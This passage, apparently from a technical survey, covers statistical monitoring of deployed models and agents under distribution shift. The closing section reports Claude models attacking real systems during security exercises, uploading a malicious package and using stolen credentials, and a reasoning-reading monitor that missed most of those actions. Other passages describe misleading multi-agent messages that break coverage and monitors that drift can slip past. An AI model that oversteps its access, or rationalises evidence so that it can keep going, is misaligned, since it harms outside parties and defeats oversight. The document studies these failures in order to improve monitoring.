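Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a more general result about an analyst who knows everything about the old data, including the labels, and the exact distribution of the new inputs. The analyst can calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if some assumption about the shift determines the probability of each label for each new input. Those probabilities are also enough to build the best possible classifier for the new data, so estimating accuracy without labels is, in general, as hard as building that classifier.

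Their example uses two overlapping bell curves, but simple counts make the same point. Suppose the bank's chatbot forwards every message containing the word "fraud" to the fraud team. Real fraud reports are 10% of messages, and the word appears in 90% of them and in 10% of all other messages. Out of 1,000 messages, the chatbot wrongly forwards 90 and misses 10, which is an error rate of 10%. Then, one week, the word appears in half of all messages. This could be a wave of real fraud or the effect of a news story:

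| | Before | Wave of fraud | News story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with the word | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| Real reports among messages with the word | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Real reports among other messages | 1.2% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Chatbot's error rate | 10% | 10% | 25.6% |

In the wave of fraud, real reports become more common but customers word their messages as before, which statisticians call label shift. The news story causes an input shift, in which more people use the word but a message containing it is still a real report half the time. A monitor that counts the word gets the same data in both cases. Any method that estimates the error correctly in one case is wrong in the other.

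Estimates without labels can still be useful. Garg and colleagues propose a method that uses the model's confidence. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of the old examples, and its confidence is below 0.6 on 10% of them. If its confidence is below 0.6 on 18% of the new examples, the method estimates an error rate of 18%. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. But it would miss the errors caused by the new overdraft fee, because the chatbot quotes the old fee with the same confidence as before.

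### When other agents agree on a wrong answer

In systems with several agents, a model's answer to a question can also depend on what the other agents have written. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested how this affects a conformal guarantee. They used four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions from the public benchmarks ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. They calibrated the answer sets on the answers each model gave when working alone. Then they asked the questions again with a fabricated conversation in which other agents named the same wrong option six times.

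The models reached the 90% coverage target when they answered alone. On the same questions, coverage fell to 73.9% when the other agents were unanimously wrong, and rose to about 94% when they disagreed with one another or all gave the right answer. With a 95% target, the loss from unanimous wrong answers was smaller (8.6 percentage points). With a 99% target it disappeared, but only because the prediction sets then contained almost every option.

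Hu and Su illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers. Suppose calibration produces the rule "keep every answer with a probability of at least 0.42". Working alone, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55, so the rule keeps it. After the model reads the other agents' messages, the right answer's probability drops to 0.25 and the wrong answer's rises to 0.70, so the rule keeps only the wrong answer. The threshold is still correct for a model working alone, but the messages have changed the probabilities it is applied to.

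Coverage fell further on some questions than it did on average. Hu and Su also combined the four models into one system by averaging their probabilities, which reduced overall coverage from 90.1% to 75.7%. On the 10% of questions where the right answer had only just cleared the threshold when the models worked alone, coverage fell from 87.3% to 47.4%. Users most need the set to contain the right answer when a model is unsure.

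Some systems act on their own when the set contains a single answer and ask a person otherwise. Hu and Su applied this rule to the questions where the other agents had changed the combined system's top answer from right to wrong. In 12.1% of these cases, the set contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it. The figure was 71.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model working alone.

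Hu and Su call the failure silent, which is true for a detector that uses only the questions. A detector that uses the answer sets would have more evidence, because the combined system produced a single answer for 44.6% of questions without the other agents and for 9.2% with them. If the other agents were involved in every question, an e-process betting on this difference would typically reach a wealth of 20 after about ten questions, without any labels. The alarm would show that the system had become less certain, but not how often the right answer was missing from its answer sets.

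It was hard to tell from calibration data which models were vulnerable. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B were about equally confident when they worked alone. Under pressure from the other agents, the probability of the right answer fell by an average of 0.75 for Qwen and 0.15 for Gemma. With a separate threshold for each model, Qwen's coverage was 61% and Gemma's stayed at 90%. A stress test before deployment predicted this better. In two sets of runs with six models each, the share of answers that a model changed under pressure had rank correlations of −0.89 and −0.71 with its coverage under pressure.

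### Why reweighting by inputs does not help

WATCH corrects for input shift by weighting inputs with density ratios, which measure only how much more or less common each input has become. In Hu and Su's experiment, every question is exactly as common as before, so every weight is 1 and the corrected threshold equals the old one. Knowing in advance which questions would come with misleading messages would not change this, because the weight depends only on the question.

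If the input included the other agents' messages, which the model also reads, the change would be an input shift, and weights could correct it in principle. However, Hu and Su argue that there is no fixed distribution from which to calculate a ratio, because an attacker writes the messages and can change them after seeing the defender's estimate.

That answer is convincing for an attacker but less so for a system whose agents make honest mistakes at a steady rate. Its operator could collect real conversations between the agents and calibrate on those. Reweighting the original calibration set would still not work, because it contains no conversations with other agents.

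Calibrating under pressure restored coverage to 90.0% overall and 83.9% in the low-confidence group. It did so by lowering the probability threshold from 0.103 to 0.009, which enlarged the average set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The system then acted on its own for only 3.6% of questions, which Hu and Su compare with 44.6% in normal conditions. Most of that drop comes from the pressure itself, which had already cut the share to 9.2% under the old threshold. The operator also has to know beforehand what kind of pressure to calibrate for.

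### Monitoring the failure rate with labels

The two-world argument does not apply to a monitor that uses graded outputs from deployment, because the failures themselves differ between the worlds. Podkopaev and Ramdas test directly whether the failure rate has passed a tolerated level:

1. The operator calculates an upper bound on the failure rate from the calibration set and chooses a tolerance, the largest increase that does not matter. For the bank, these might be 5% and one percentage point.
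2. As graded live conversations arrive, the operator calculates a lower bound on the average failure rate since launch. The method for this bound allows for repeated checks, so all of its values are correct together with a chosen probability.
3. The operator raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance, which is 6% for the bank.

A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. If each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This limit holds however the live data drift, as long as the conversations are independent, so the monitor avoids the constant alarms that Han and Qu found. It also holds if labels arrive late or in batches.

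The test tolerates drift because it tracks the average failure rate since launch, but this can delay detection of a change. Suppose the chatbot fails in 3% of its first 100,000 conversations and in 10% of all later ones. The average does not pass 6% until another 75,000 conversations, and the test should not raise an alarm before then. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The operator then controls the average time until a false alarm (the average run length) rather than the chance of ever raising one.

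An average over all topics can also hide a decline in one of them. In an experiment in *Who Drifted*, the quality of an assistant's replies declined slightly on one topic. A monitor that tracked the overall average never detected this, even when a strong model graded 30% of the replies. Separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same amount of grading, though not in every run.

Grading is the main expense, and a model can do part of it. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a model to grade most outputs and a few human labels to correct the estimated failure rate. Suppose the model marks 4% of a large sample as failures. On a smaller sample, people mark 6% as failures and the model marks 5%. The model's rate is one point too low on the smaller sample, so the corrected estimate for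 the large sample is 5%. The correction removes the model's bias, however bad the model is, and the limit on false alarms still holds.

In their language-model test, each step provided one question with a true label and 15 without. The failure rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, a modest improvement on step 530 when the monitor used only the true labels. About 3,500 questions had passed since the failure rate crossed the tolerated level. The default settings also allow a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay.

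### Monitoring without labels

For some predictions the true label comes too late to be useful. A lender, for example, learns only after months or years whether a borrower repays. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with an error estimator, a second model that predicts the size of the main model's error from the input.

The method can work with a quite inaccurate estimator, because the estimator only has to separate inputs with large errors from the rest. Using labelled data, the operator chooses a cut-off above which the estimator flags an input. Suppose that 8% of the calibration inputs are correctly flagged as having large errors and 2% are falsely flagged. If the estimator later flags 18% of live inputs, the operator subtracts two percentage points for false flags and concludes that at least 16% have large errors.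 The full method also allows for sampling error and repeated checks.

The subtraction assumes that false flags are no more common in production than in calibration. Without this assumption, all eight extra points could be false flags. Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption on labelled data, and it held only about half of the time. Most violations were small, often less than one percentage point. In production, an operator without labels cannot check whether the assumption holds.

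Across thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. The researchers created these shifts by leaving certain groups out of the training data and then bringing them back, which mainly changes the inputs. In a harder test with United States census data, they trained models to predict incomes in one state in 2014 and applied them to other states and years. The method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts in this test, and 2% of its alarms were false. The link between people's characteristics and their incomes probably differs between states and years, and an estimator trained on the old link cannot detect that change.

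The new overdraft fee leaves the questions unchanged, so the estimator flags as many as before and raises no alarm. The assumption about false flags still holds, because more errors among the flagged questions can only reduce the number of false flags. The theorem therefore still applies, but it limits only false alarms, and the monitor misses the whole change. Zhang and colleagues use a few true labels because they consider the assumptions behind label-free monitors hard to validate.

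### What reweighting and new labels repaired

Priye and colleagues compared these repairs under controlled shifts. They used CLINC150, a public dataset of requests that an assistant must sort by purpose, and again required 90% of the answers released by the gate to be correct. In one series of tests, they raised the share of requests outside the system's topics to 30%, which is a label shift. In another, they left the requests unchanged and turned a fraction of the system's confident correct answers into errors, which is a conditional shift.

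| Shift | Repair | Released answers that were correct | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests off-topic | Exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests off-topic | Estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Conditional, 5% severity | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Conditional, 10% severity | New labels | No certificate | None |

Without repair, only 75.3% of released answers were correct when 30% of requests were off-topic. Exact weights fixed this, but computing them requires knowing how common off-topic requests have become. When the researchers estimated the weights, as an operator would have to, the gate missed its target. Weights do not help under the conditional shift, as in Hu and Su's experiment. New labels worked at 5% severity, though the gate withheld almost half of its answers. At 10% severity, with new labels, it correctly withheld all of them.

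An operator has to notice a shift before repairing it. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a conditional shift of 2.5% severity within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of runs, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that no shift of that size has occurred. If each probe is one request, the monitor had about 100 labels, and the shift would have added at most two or three errors among them. No method could reliably detect the shift from so few labels. Even a single test at a fixed time needs about 540 labels to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7.5% with 80% probability, which would take nearly 11,000 requests at the same labelling rate.

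### When a model does the grading

The calculations so far treat labels as correct. In practice a language model often grades the outputs, and its mistakes affect both the bound and the monitor. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works with a grader that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. If f is the true failure rate, such a grader reports

0.7f + 0.1(1 − f) = 0.1 + 0.6f.

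If a grader misses 30% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable outputs, a true failure rate of 5% appears as 13%, and a rate of 50% appears as 40%. The grader overstates the failure rate when failures are rare and understates it when they are common. Grading more outputs reduces random error but not this bias. Evaluators can correct the bias by having people grade a sample, using it to estimate the grader's two error rates, and then estimating the true failure rate from the observed one.

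When failures are very rare, the grader's most important errors are the failures it misses. Suppose a grader never rejects a good reply but misses 30% of failures, and it finds none in 3,000 conversations. The rule of three gives a bound of 0.1% on the rate of failures the grader can catch. Because it catches only 70% of failures, the bound on the rate of all failures is 0.1% divided by 0.7, or about 0.14%. If the grader missed 90% of failures, the bound would be 1%.

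If the grader's error rates stay constant, a monitor that compares its old and new verdicts will not raise extra false alarms, but it will be less sensitive. A rise in the true failure rate from 5% to 10% appears in the grader's verdicts as a rise from 13% to 16%. Detecting this smaller, noisier change takes about five times as many graded conversations as it would with an error-free grader.

The correction also becomes unstable when the grader is poor. Solving the equation means dividing by 0.6, which is 1 minus the sum of the grader's two error rates. If those rates were 50% and 40%, the operator would divide by 0.1, and any sampling error in the reported rate would grow tenfold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines such a case with biology questions. Its diagnostics showed that the comparison was unreliable but did not fully fix the problem.

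### When the grader changes

A model grader is usually a commercial service, and its supplier may update it without notice. A stricter version makes an unchanged product appear to get worse, while a more lenient one can hide a real decline. If the product's quality falls by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the new grader adds 0.06 to every score, the monitor records an improvement of 0.01.

*Who Drifted* separates changes in the product from changes in the grader by using anchors, a fixed set of old outputs with human ratings. After every fifth live output, the current grader rescores a randomly chosen anchor. The product cannot affect these scores, so an e-process on them tests only for a change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human ratings. If this e-process raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of outputs after it, the operator attributes the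 change to the grader. Otherwise, the operator attributes it to the product.

The tests included a real update from one Gemini model to another, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. With 200 anchors, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries. A stricter scoring prompt then lowered most scores, by up to 0.15 for replies and 0.23 for summaries. With a waiting period of 300 outputs, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on replies and in all 120 on summaries. But the anchors have to register a grader change faster than the main monitor does. In a test with a larger artificial drop in scores, only 50 anchors, a check every 20 outputs and a shorter waiting period, the method attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the grader had changed.

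In half of the runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also become worse. The method still identifies only the grader as the problem, because a monitor with a faulty grader cannot provide reliable evidence about the product. An operator who took this result to mean that the product was fine would leave a real decline uncorrected.

Fixed anchors also cannot reveal the problem Lonkar warned of, in which an unchanged grader misses more failures because the product's style has changed. The grader's scores on the old anchors would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues' correction does cover this case, because it compares the grader with true labels on current outputs at every step. In their test, this required one true label for every 15 outputs that the model graded alone, for as long as monitoring continued. Anyone labelling outputs for the bank would also have to know that the overdraft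 fee had changed.

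## Agents that change their own environment

Labels can show that a failure rate has risen while the inputs stayed the same, but not why it rose. An agent's own earlier work may be the cause, in which case the change is a self-caused shift.

Suppose the bank's software team starts using a coding agent. In its first week, the agent adds a currency field to the payments code and writes a helper function that rounds every amount to two decimal places. The tests pass, a developer accepts the change, and every later task starts from code that contains the helper. In March, someone asks the agent to support the Kuwaiti dinar, which has three decimal places. The agent uses the helper and payments lose their last digit, though the same request might have gone well before the helper existed.

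An agent's success can also lead its developers to give it harder tasks, which raises its failure rate. Suppose an agent fails on 4% of routine tasks and 16% of hard ones, and a quarter of the tasks in the test were hard, so the measured failure rate was 7%. After two good months, the developers trust the agent with more of the hard tasks. Once half of its tasks are hard, it fails 10% of the time.

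The harder tasks are an input shift. The helper function causes a conditional shift if the input is only the request, and an input shift if the input also includes the code repository. Either way, calibration data from a previous agent misrepresent both effects, because that agent left behind different code and its users formed different habits.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of such loops for predictive models in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

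The theory replaces the single fixed distribution of ordinary statistics with a map D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it causes:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z follows D(θ).

Because θ appears twice, changing the model also changes the data that determine how good it is.

Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add 0.4 percentage points to the default rate. The lender first predicts 6%, and 8.4% default. It retrains on these data and predicts 8.4%, and 9.4% default. The next round gives 9.7%, and the default rate eventually settles at 10%, where it matches the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when it is the best model for the data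 it causes, so that retraining on those data returns the same model.

Retraining settles here because the feedback factor, 0.4, is less than 1. The general condition is ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the parameters, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The lender uses squared error as the loss, so γ/β is 1. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. For example, a navigation app might predict a jam on a certain road. Drivers avoid the road, so it stays clear. The app retrains and predicts a clear road, so everyone takes it and causes a jam. The predictions alternate forever, and no stable model exists.

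A stable model may still be a bad one. The lender's own interest rates cause four percentage points of its 10% default rate. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the feedback is weak and the loss is well behaved, every stable model is close to the one with the lowest performative risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case with stronger feedback in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk, and calls stability a "vacuous guarantee of performance" in such settings. A change detector that starts after retraining has settled would raise no alarm in either case, because the data no longer change.

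The theory does not fit the coding agent well. It assumes that a given model leads to the same distribution of data whenever it is deployed. The agent's edits stay in the repository, so the same agent works on different code in June than in January. The theory's convergence results also require small changes in the model to have small effects on the data, but a new version that can handle database migrations may attract requests that nobody made before.

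### Coverage when the system chooses its own data

Conformal prediction can remain valid under some self-caused shifts if the operator knows enough about them. Its standard proof assumes that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example is equally likely. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), Prinster, Stanton and colleagues show that the proof also works when the orderings have unequal probabilities, if the operator knows those probabilities.

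Suppose two calibration examples and one new example have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, in an unknown order. Two of the six possible orderings end with 0.9, so if all six are equally likely, the new example has a one in three chance of having that score. But if the system seeks out difficult cases, those two orderings might have a combined probability of 60%. The score of 0.9 then gets a weight of 0.6, and the conformal threshold is computed using these weights instead of equal ones. With the right weights, coverage reaches its target for any joint distribution that has a probability density.

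In general, nobody can do this calculation. Ten calibration examples and one new example have about 40 million possible orderings, and with 20 calibration examples the number rises to about 5 × 10¹⁹. The operator would also have to know the joint distribution of the data, and people use conformal prediction mainly because they do not know it.

The calculation becomes manageable when the system chooses its own inputs and the link between inputs and answers stays fixed. The unknown probabilities of the answers then appear in every ordering and cancel out. This leaves only the probabilities with which the system chose its inputs, which the operator can read from the system's program. For instance, if a laboratory's model picks which protein to make next, each calibration example is weighted by how much more often the model now picks that type of protein. These ratios are known, whereas WATCH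 has to estimate them with a classifier, the step that failed in Leong's tests.

The exact calculation is still too large over many steps. With 32 starting examples, the tenth choice requires roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ terms. Prinster and colleagues therefore use only the most recent choices. Using only the last three reduces the number of terms to about 69,000.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on simulated protein design with two sets of fluorescent proteins. With a neural network as the predictor, coverage stayed at its target through all ten design steps when the calculation used the last three or four choices. Standard conformal prediction and a correction for a single step both lost coverage. In a separate test, the model selected the examples with the most uncertain predictions, and coverage held for 70 steps. But the protein prediction intervals were sometimes infinitely wide, because the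 model had moved too far from its starting data. Limiting how strongly the model could favour particular proteins made the intervals finite again. Prinster and colleagues see this as a general dilemma, because controlling an environment changes it, while statistics requires consistency.

The operator of an open-ended agent could record only some of the probabilities that the method needs. A language model computes a probability for each token it writes, so an operator who runs the model can record how likely each command was. But the formula also requires the probability that the agent, at each step, would have chosen the inputs it met at other steps. If the agent picks its next job from a list of 50 open tickets, the operator can record all 50 probabilities. If the agent writes free text, many wordings amount to the same command, and the operator would have to add up their probabilities.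 And no log contains the probability that a developer would make a certain request, that a website would return a certain page or that another agent would send a certain message.

The fixed link between inputs and answers is just as hard to ensure. The same command must produce the same distribution of results whenever the agent runs it. In a code repository, this is plausible only if the input includes the complete state of the code. But the agent is very unlikely to see last month's code again, so last month's examples get weights near zero. Almost all the weight then falls on the new example, whose score is unknown, so the method has to return every possible answer.

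### Recalibrating until the loop settles

Another approach is to let the system change its environment, measure the result and recalibrate. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) does this for a robot that moves among other robots. The robot predicts where the others will go and sets a safety margin using conformal prediction on earlier prediction errors. A wider margin changes the robot's path. The others react, and their movements may become harder to predict, so the old margin may no longer be wide enough.

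Binny and Dixit's procedure is a loop:

1. The robot runs without a margin, and the researchers record a batch of encounters.
2. They compute the margin that would cover the prediction errors at the chosen rate.
3. They run the robot with the new margin and record a fresh batch.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the margin stops changing.

For example, suppose a margin of 1 metre is needed to cover the errors that occur without one, and each metre of margin adds half a metre to the errors. The successive margins are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 metres, approaching 2. If each metre of margin added more than a metre to the errors, the margins would grow without limit. Binny and Dixit's convergence theorem generalises this example. It uses two constants, which limit how much the margin can change when the distribution of encounters changes and how much that distribution can change when the margin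 does. If the product of the constants is below 1, the loop converges to a single distribution, as the lender's retraining does.

In simulations with two and three robots, the procedure improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other methods based on conformal prediction. The theorem requires the robot's behaviour to change smoothly with the margin, which excludes a planner that abruptly switches from passing on the left to passing on the right.

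The theorem also does not guarantee coverage after each update, as Cherenson and Panagou (2026) point out in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, so a system can be unsafe before it converges. In the example, the robot runs with a 1-metre margin when it needs 1.5 metres. Cherenson and Panagou calculate a limit on how much an update can raise the error in any one mission and add it to the margin in advance. If 1 metre covers 95% of missions and the update can add at most 0.3 metres to the error in any of them, a margin of 1.3 metres still covers 95% after the update. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses the same idea for a single planner and treats each change of policy as if an adversary had disturbed the data.

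For a robot, such limits can come from physics, since it cannot accelerate arbitrarily fast. Nobody has a comparable limit for a language model, where one more sentence in the repository's instructions may change everything the agent does. If the score is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the only certain limit on how much it can change is 1, which makes the margin useless. Binny and Dixit's loop does not need such a limit, but it needs a fresh batch of graded data in every round and an environment that responds the same way each time. The coding agent's repository, however, has changed by the time the next round begins.

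### Treating a whole task as one observation

Cherenson and Panagou's robots influence one another throughout a mission, so their errors are not independent. The researchers therefore give each mission a single score for each class of robot. For example, if at least four of five robots have to stay within their error limit, the score is the fourth smallest of the five errors. The robots' errors may then depend on one another in any way, provided the missions are independent.

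*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to agents based on language models, with the trajectory as the unit. It starts from a verifier, a model that scores the agent's progress after every step, for example by estimating the probability that the final answer will be right. An operator could stop the agent whenever the score drops below some threshold, but would have no guarantee about how many good trajectories this would end.

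E-valuator turns the scores into a sequential test. The null hypothesis is that the trajectory will succeed. After each step, the evidence against it is the ratio

M = (probability of these scores in failed trajectories) / (probability of these scores in successful ones).

The operator estimates M from graded trajectories by training a simple classifier for each step. Suppose 60% of the graded trajectories succeeded, and the classifier gives a new trajectory a 20% chance of success after its third step. The odds of failure are 4 to 1 for the new trajectory and 2 to 3 overall, so M is 4 divided by 2/3, which is 6.

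With the exact ratio, M would be an e-process, and raising an alarm when M reaches 20 would stop at most 5% of successful trajectories. An estimated ratio lacks this guarantee, so Sadhuka and colleagues record the highest value that M reaches in each of a separate set of successful trajectories, and choose a threshold that exceeds most of these peaks. The steps within a trajectory can depend on one another in any way, because only the trajectory's peak determines whether it triggers an alarm.

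To limit false alarms to 10%, Sadhuka and colleagues allow 9% for the threshold and 1% for the chance that the calibration set was misleading. The calibration set must then contain at least 49 successful trajectories, because 0.91⁴⁹ is just under 1%. With fewer, the procedure sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm.

They tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and general or medical questions, with two agents that call tools and one model that reasons step by step. It kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all six. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the results with a limit of 40% were:

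| Method | Successful trajectories stopped | Failed trajectories stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Stopping hopeless attempts early also saves computation. On one set of mathematics problems, the model kept 86% of its original accuracy with 84% of the tokens.

A limit on false alarms matters most to someone who wants to save money. A safety claim depends mainly on the share of failures that raise no alarm, which this guarantee does not limit. Sadhuka and colleagues note that an operator can swap the two hypotheses to control missed failures instead. The threshold is then set using failed trajectories. If the agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, collecting 49 failures takes about 49,000 graded tasks.

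The remaining assumption is that new successful trajectories are independent draws from the same distribution as the successful ones in the calibration set. This is reasonable for exam questions, since answering one does not change the next, but it fails for the coding agent, whose 500th task starts from code shaped by the first 499. The operator could instead treat all the work on one repository as a single observation, but then collecting 49 successful projects of 200 tasks each would take 9,800 tasks. The bank has only one payments system, so it would have only one observation of that system.

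### Fixed and moving baselines

Even without a bound on failures, an operator may want an alarm when an agent starts to behave differently. The alarm needs a baseline, which is hard to choose if the agent learns.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents, all running GPT-4o mini with a memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed from time to time, as the answer to "What is the weather today?" does. Each agent began with its own share of the answers and learned the rest by asking the others. Agents that never replaced an old answer soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, which is no better than guessing. Agents that updated their memories did much better, so in this simulation a change in behaviour was a sign that the agents were working properly.

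The researchers summarised the group's behaviour at each step as one number and monitored it with a control chart, which raises an alarm when the number is too many standard deviations from its baseline average. The chart raised repeated alarms as the agents kept learning when the baseline was fixed at steps 100 to 300, but the number stayed mostly within the alarm limits when the baseline was the latest 200 steps.

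But a moving baseline also absorbs changes that the operator would want to know about. Helm and colleagues prove that after a sudden and lasting change, the probability of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate once the whole window lies after the change, because the baseline then reflects only the new behaviour. The proof assumes that the values are independent and that their distribution keeps its shape and only moves up or down. The researchers acknowledge that their own simulated data are not independent draws from a stable distribution.

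The alarms can stop well before new values fill the window. Suppose the bank's coding agent edits files outside its assigned folder in 5% of tasks, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The baseline is the previous 30 days, and an alarm triggers when the rate is more than three standard deviations above the baseline average. The rate then jumps to 8%, six standard deviations above the average, and stays there. As the new values enter the baseline, they raise its average and, more importantly, its standard deviation. By the third day the rate is only about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and by the fourth about 2.6, which no longer triggers an alarm. If the operator dismisses the first three alarms as a glitch, there may be no further alarms.

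If the baseline is updated with recent data, a slow enough change may become part of it without ever raising an alarm, whether or not anyone intends harm. A CUSUM has the same problem if it takes its reference from recent data. If its reference is fixed, it raises the same false alarms as any other method with a fixed baseline.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that, under suitable conditions, no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every adversary. They have proved this only for the kinds of control chart they studied. A related theorem in Balachandran (2026), *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives the conjecture some support. It covers detectors that flag unusual inputs without using labels. Normal inputs may drift until some of them look unusual, or outliers may arrive that look just like those drifted inputs. The two cases can produce identical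 streams of inputs, so a detector has to treat them the same way. If a detector keeps false flags to 10% even when normal inputs drift, and 5% of the inputs are outliers of this kind, it can catch at most 69% of those outliers.

Labels avoid this problem, at least for failures that a grader can recognise. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas compares the failure rate with a fixed tolerated level, not with the agent's past behaviour. The bank's agent can change its methods every week without raising an alarm, as long as its failure rate stays within the limit, and a slow rise in that rate counts as much as a sudden one. A long record of few failures can still delay the alarm. The conjecture is therefore most convincing for monitors that track only behaviour, without separate evidence of whether it is good.

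### Reference sets that fill up with new data

Some of the betting monitors described earlier have a milder form of the same problem. A conformal test martingale ranks each new score among all the scores so far, including those that arrived after a change. Suppose it starts with 300 old scores, and after a change every new score is higher than all of them. The first new score ranks at the top. After 300 new scores, half of the reference set is new, and the next score ranks on average 75% of the way up. After 900 new scores, the average is about 63%, not far from the 50% expected when nothing has changed. The wealth already won remains, but each new observation adds less to it.

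Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, call this test-time contamination and avoid it by keeping the reference set fixed. But sampling error in a fixed set can make every bet slightly favourable when nothing has changed, as with the small calibration sets of Zhou and colleagues. Shaer and colleagues therefore subtract an allowance for this error from every bet:

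bet multiplier = 1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|e.

Here p is the new score's rank on a scale from 0 to 1, η is the size and direction of the stake, and e is the largest plausible error in the ranks for a reference set of that size. With 500 reference scores and 90% confidence, e is about 0.055. A change that moves the average rank to 0.53 is then too small to bet on, while one that moves it to 0.75 is clearly profitable.

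The limit on false alarms holds for at least 90% of possible reference sets. Shaer and colleagues also prove that the monitor will eventually raise an alarm for changes larger than the allowance, and they bound the expected delay. They know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for conformal test martingales. On photographs with artificial damage such as blur or noise, the new monitor was generally faster than the standard one when the reference set had at least 500 images. With 100 images, the allowance was too large.

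This repair removes the dilution but does not change the baseline. The null hypothesis is still that nothing has changed since the reference sample, so an agent that keeps learning will keep triggering alarms.

A detector can also cause its own shift. Some detectors keep a memory of inputs they have classified as unusual and compare new inputs with it. If they store a few normal inputs by mistake, similar normal inputs start to look unusual, and the detectors store those as well. Balachandran tested such a detector on image, text and document data in 96 settings. When outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, normal inputs came to make up more than 90% of the memory, and the detector became worse than a version that never updated. Checking every candidate for the memory against a set of examples that the detector could not alter kept the share of wrong entries to about 11% or less.

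Freezing everything was not safe either. Balachandran calibrated a detector once on training data, with a target of 10% false flags, but the rate was 19.4% on later data because the normal inputs had drifted.

### A false assumption about the environment

A system can also do damage because its environment differs from the description its operators rely on. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises, in which the model had to find secret information on a target machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from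 one of them to enter a security company's database.

A failure bound from properly isolated exercises would not have applied here. In a sealed environment, attacking any reachable machine harms nobody, so a grader would have no reason to count it as a failure. With the network open, the same action in response to the same prompt can harm a real company. This is a conditional shift, and a detector that compared the prompts with those of earlier exercises would not have detected it.

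A detector that read the results of the model's commands might have done better, because they contained signs of the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for such signs, including public network addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the search selected and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. But this was a direct search for internet access, which does not require a reference distribution.

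The open network does not fully explain the incidents. Anthropic now attributes them partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness. In July, it had described the first three as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. But when researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

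When Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the same written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers left only the actions and their results in the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning therefore relies partly on evidence produced by the system it is supposed to check.

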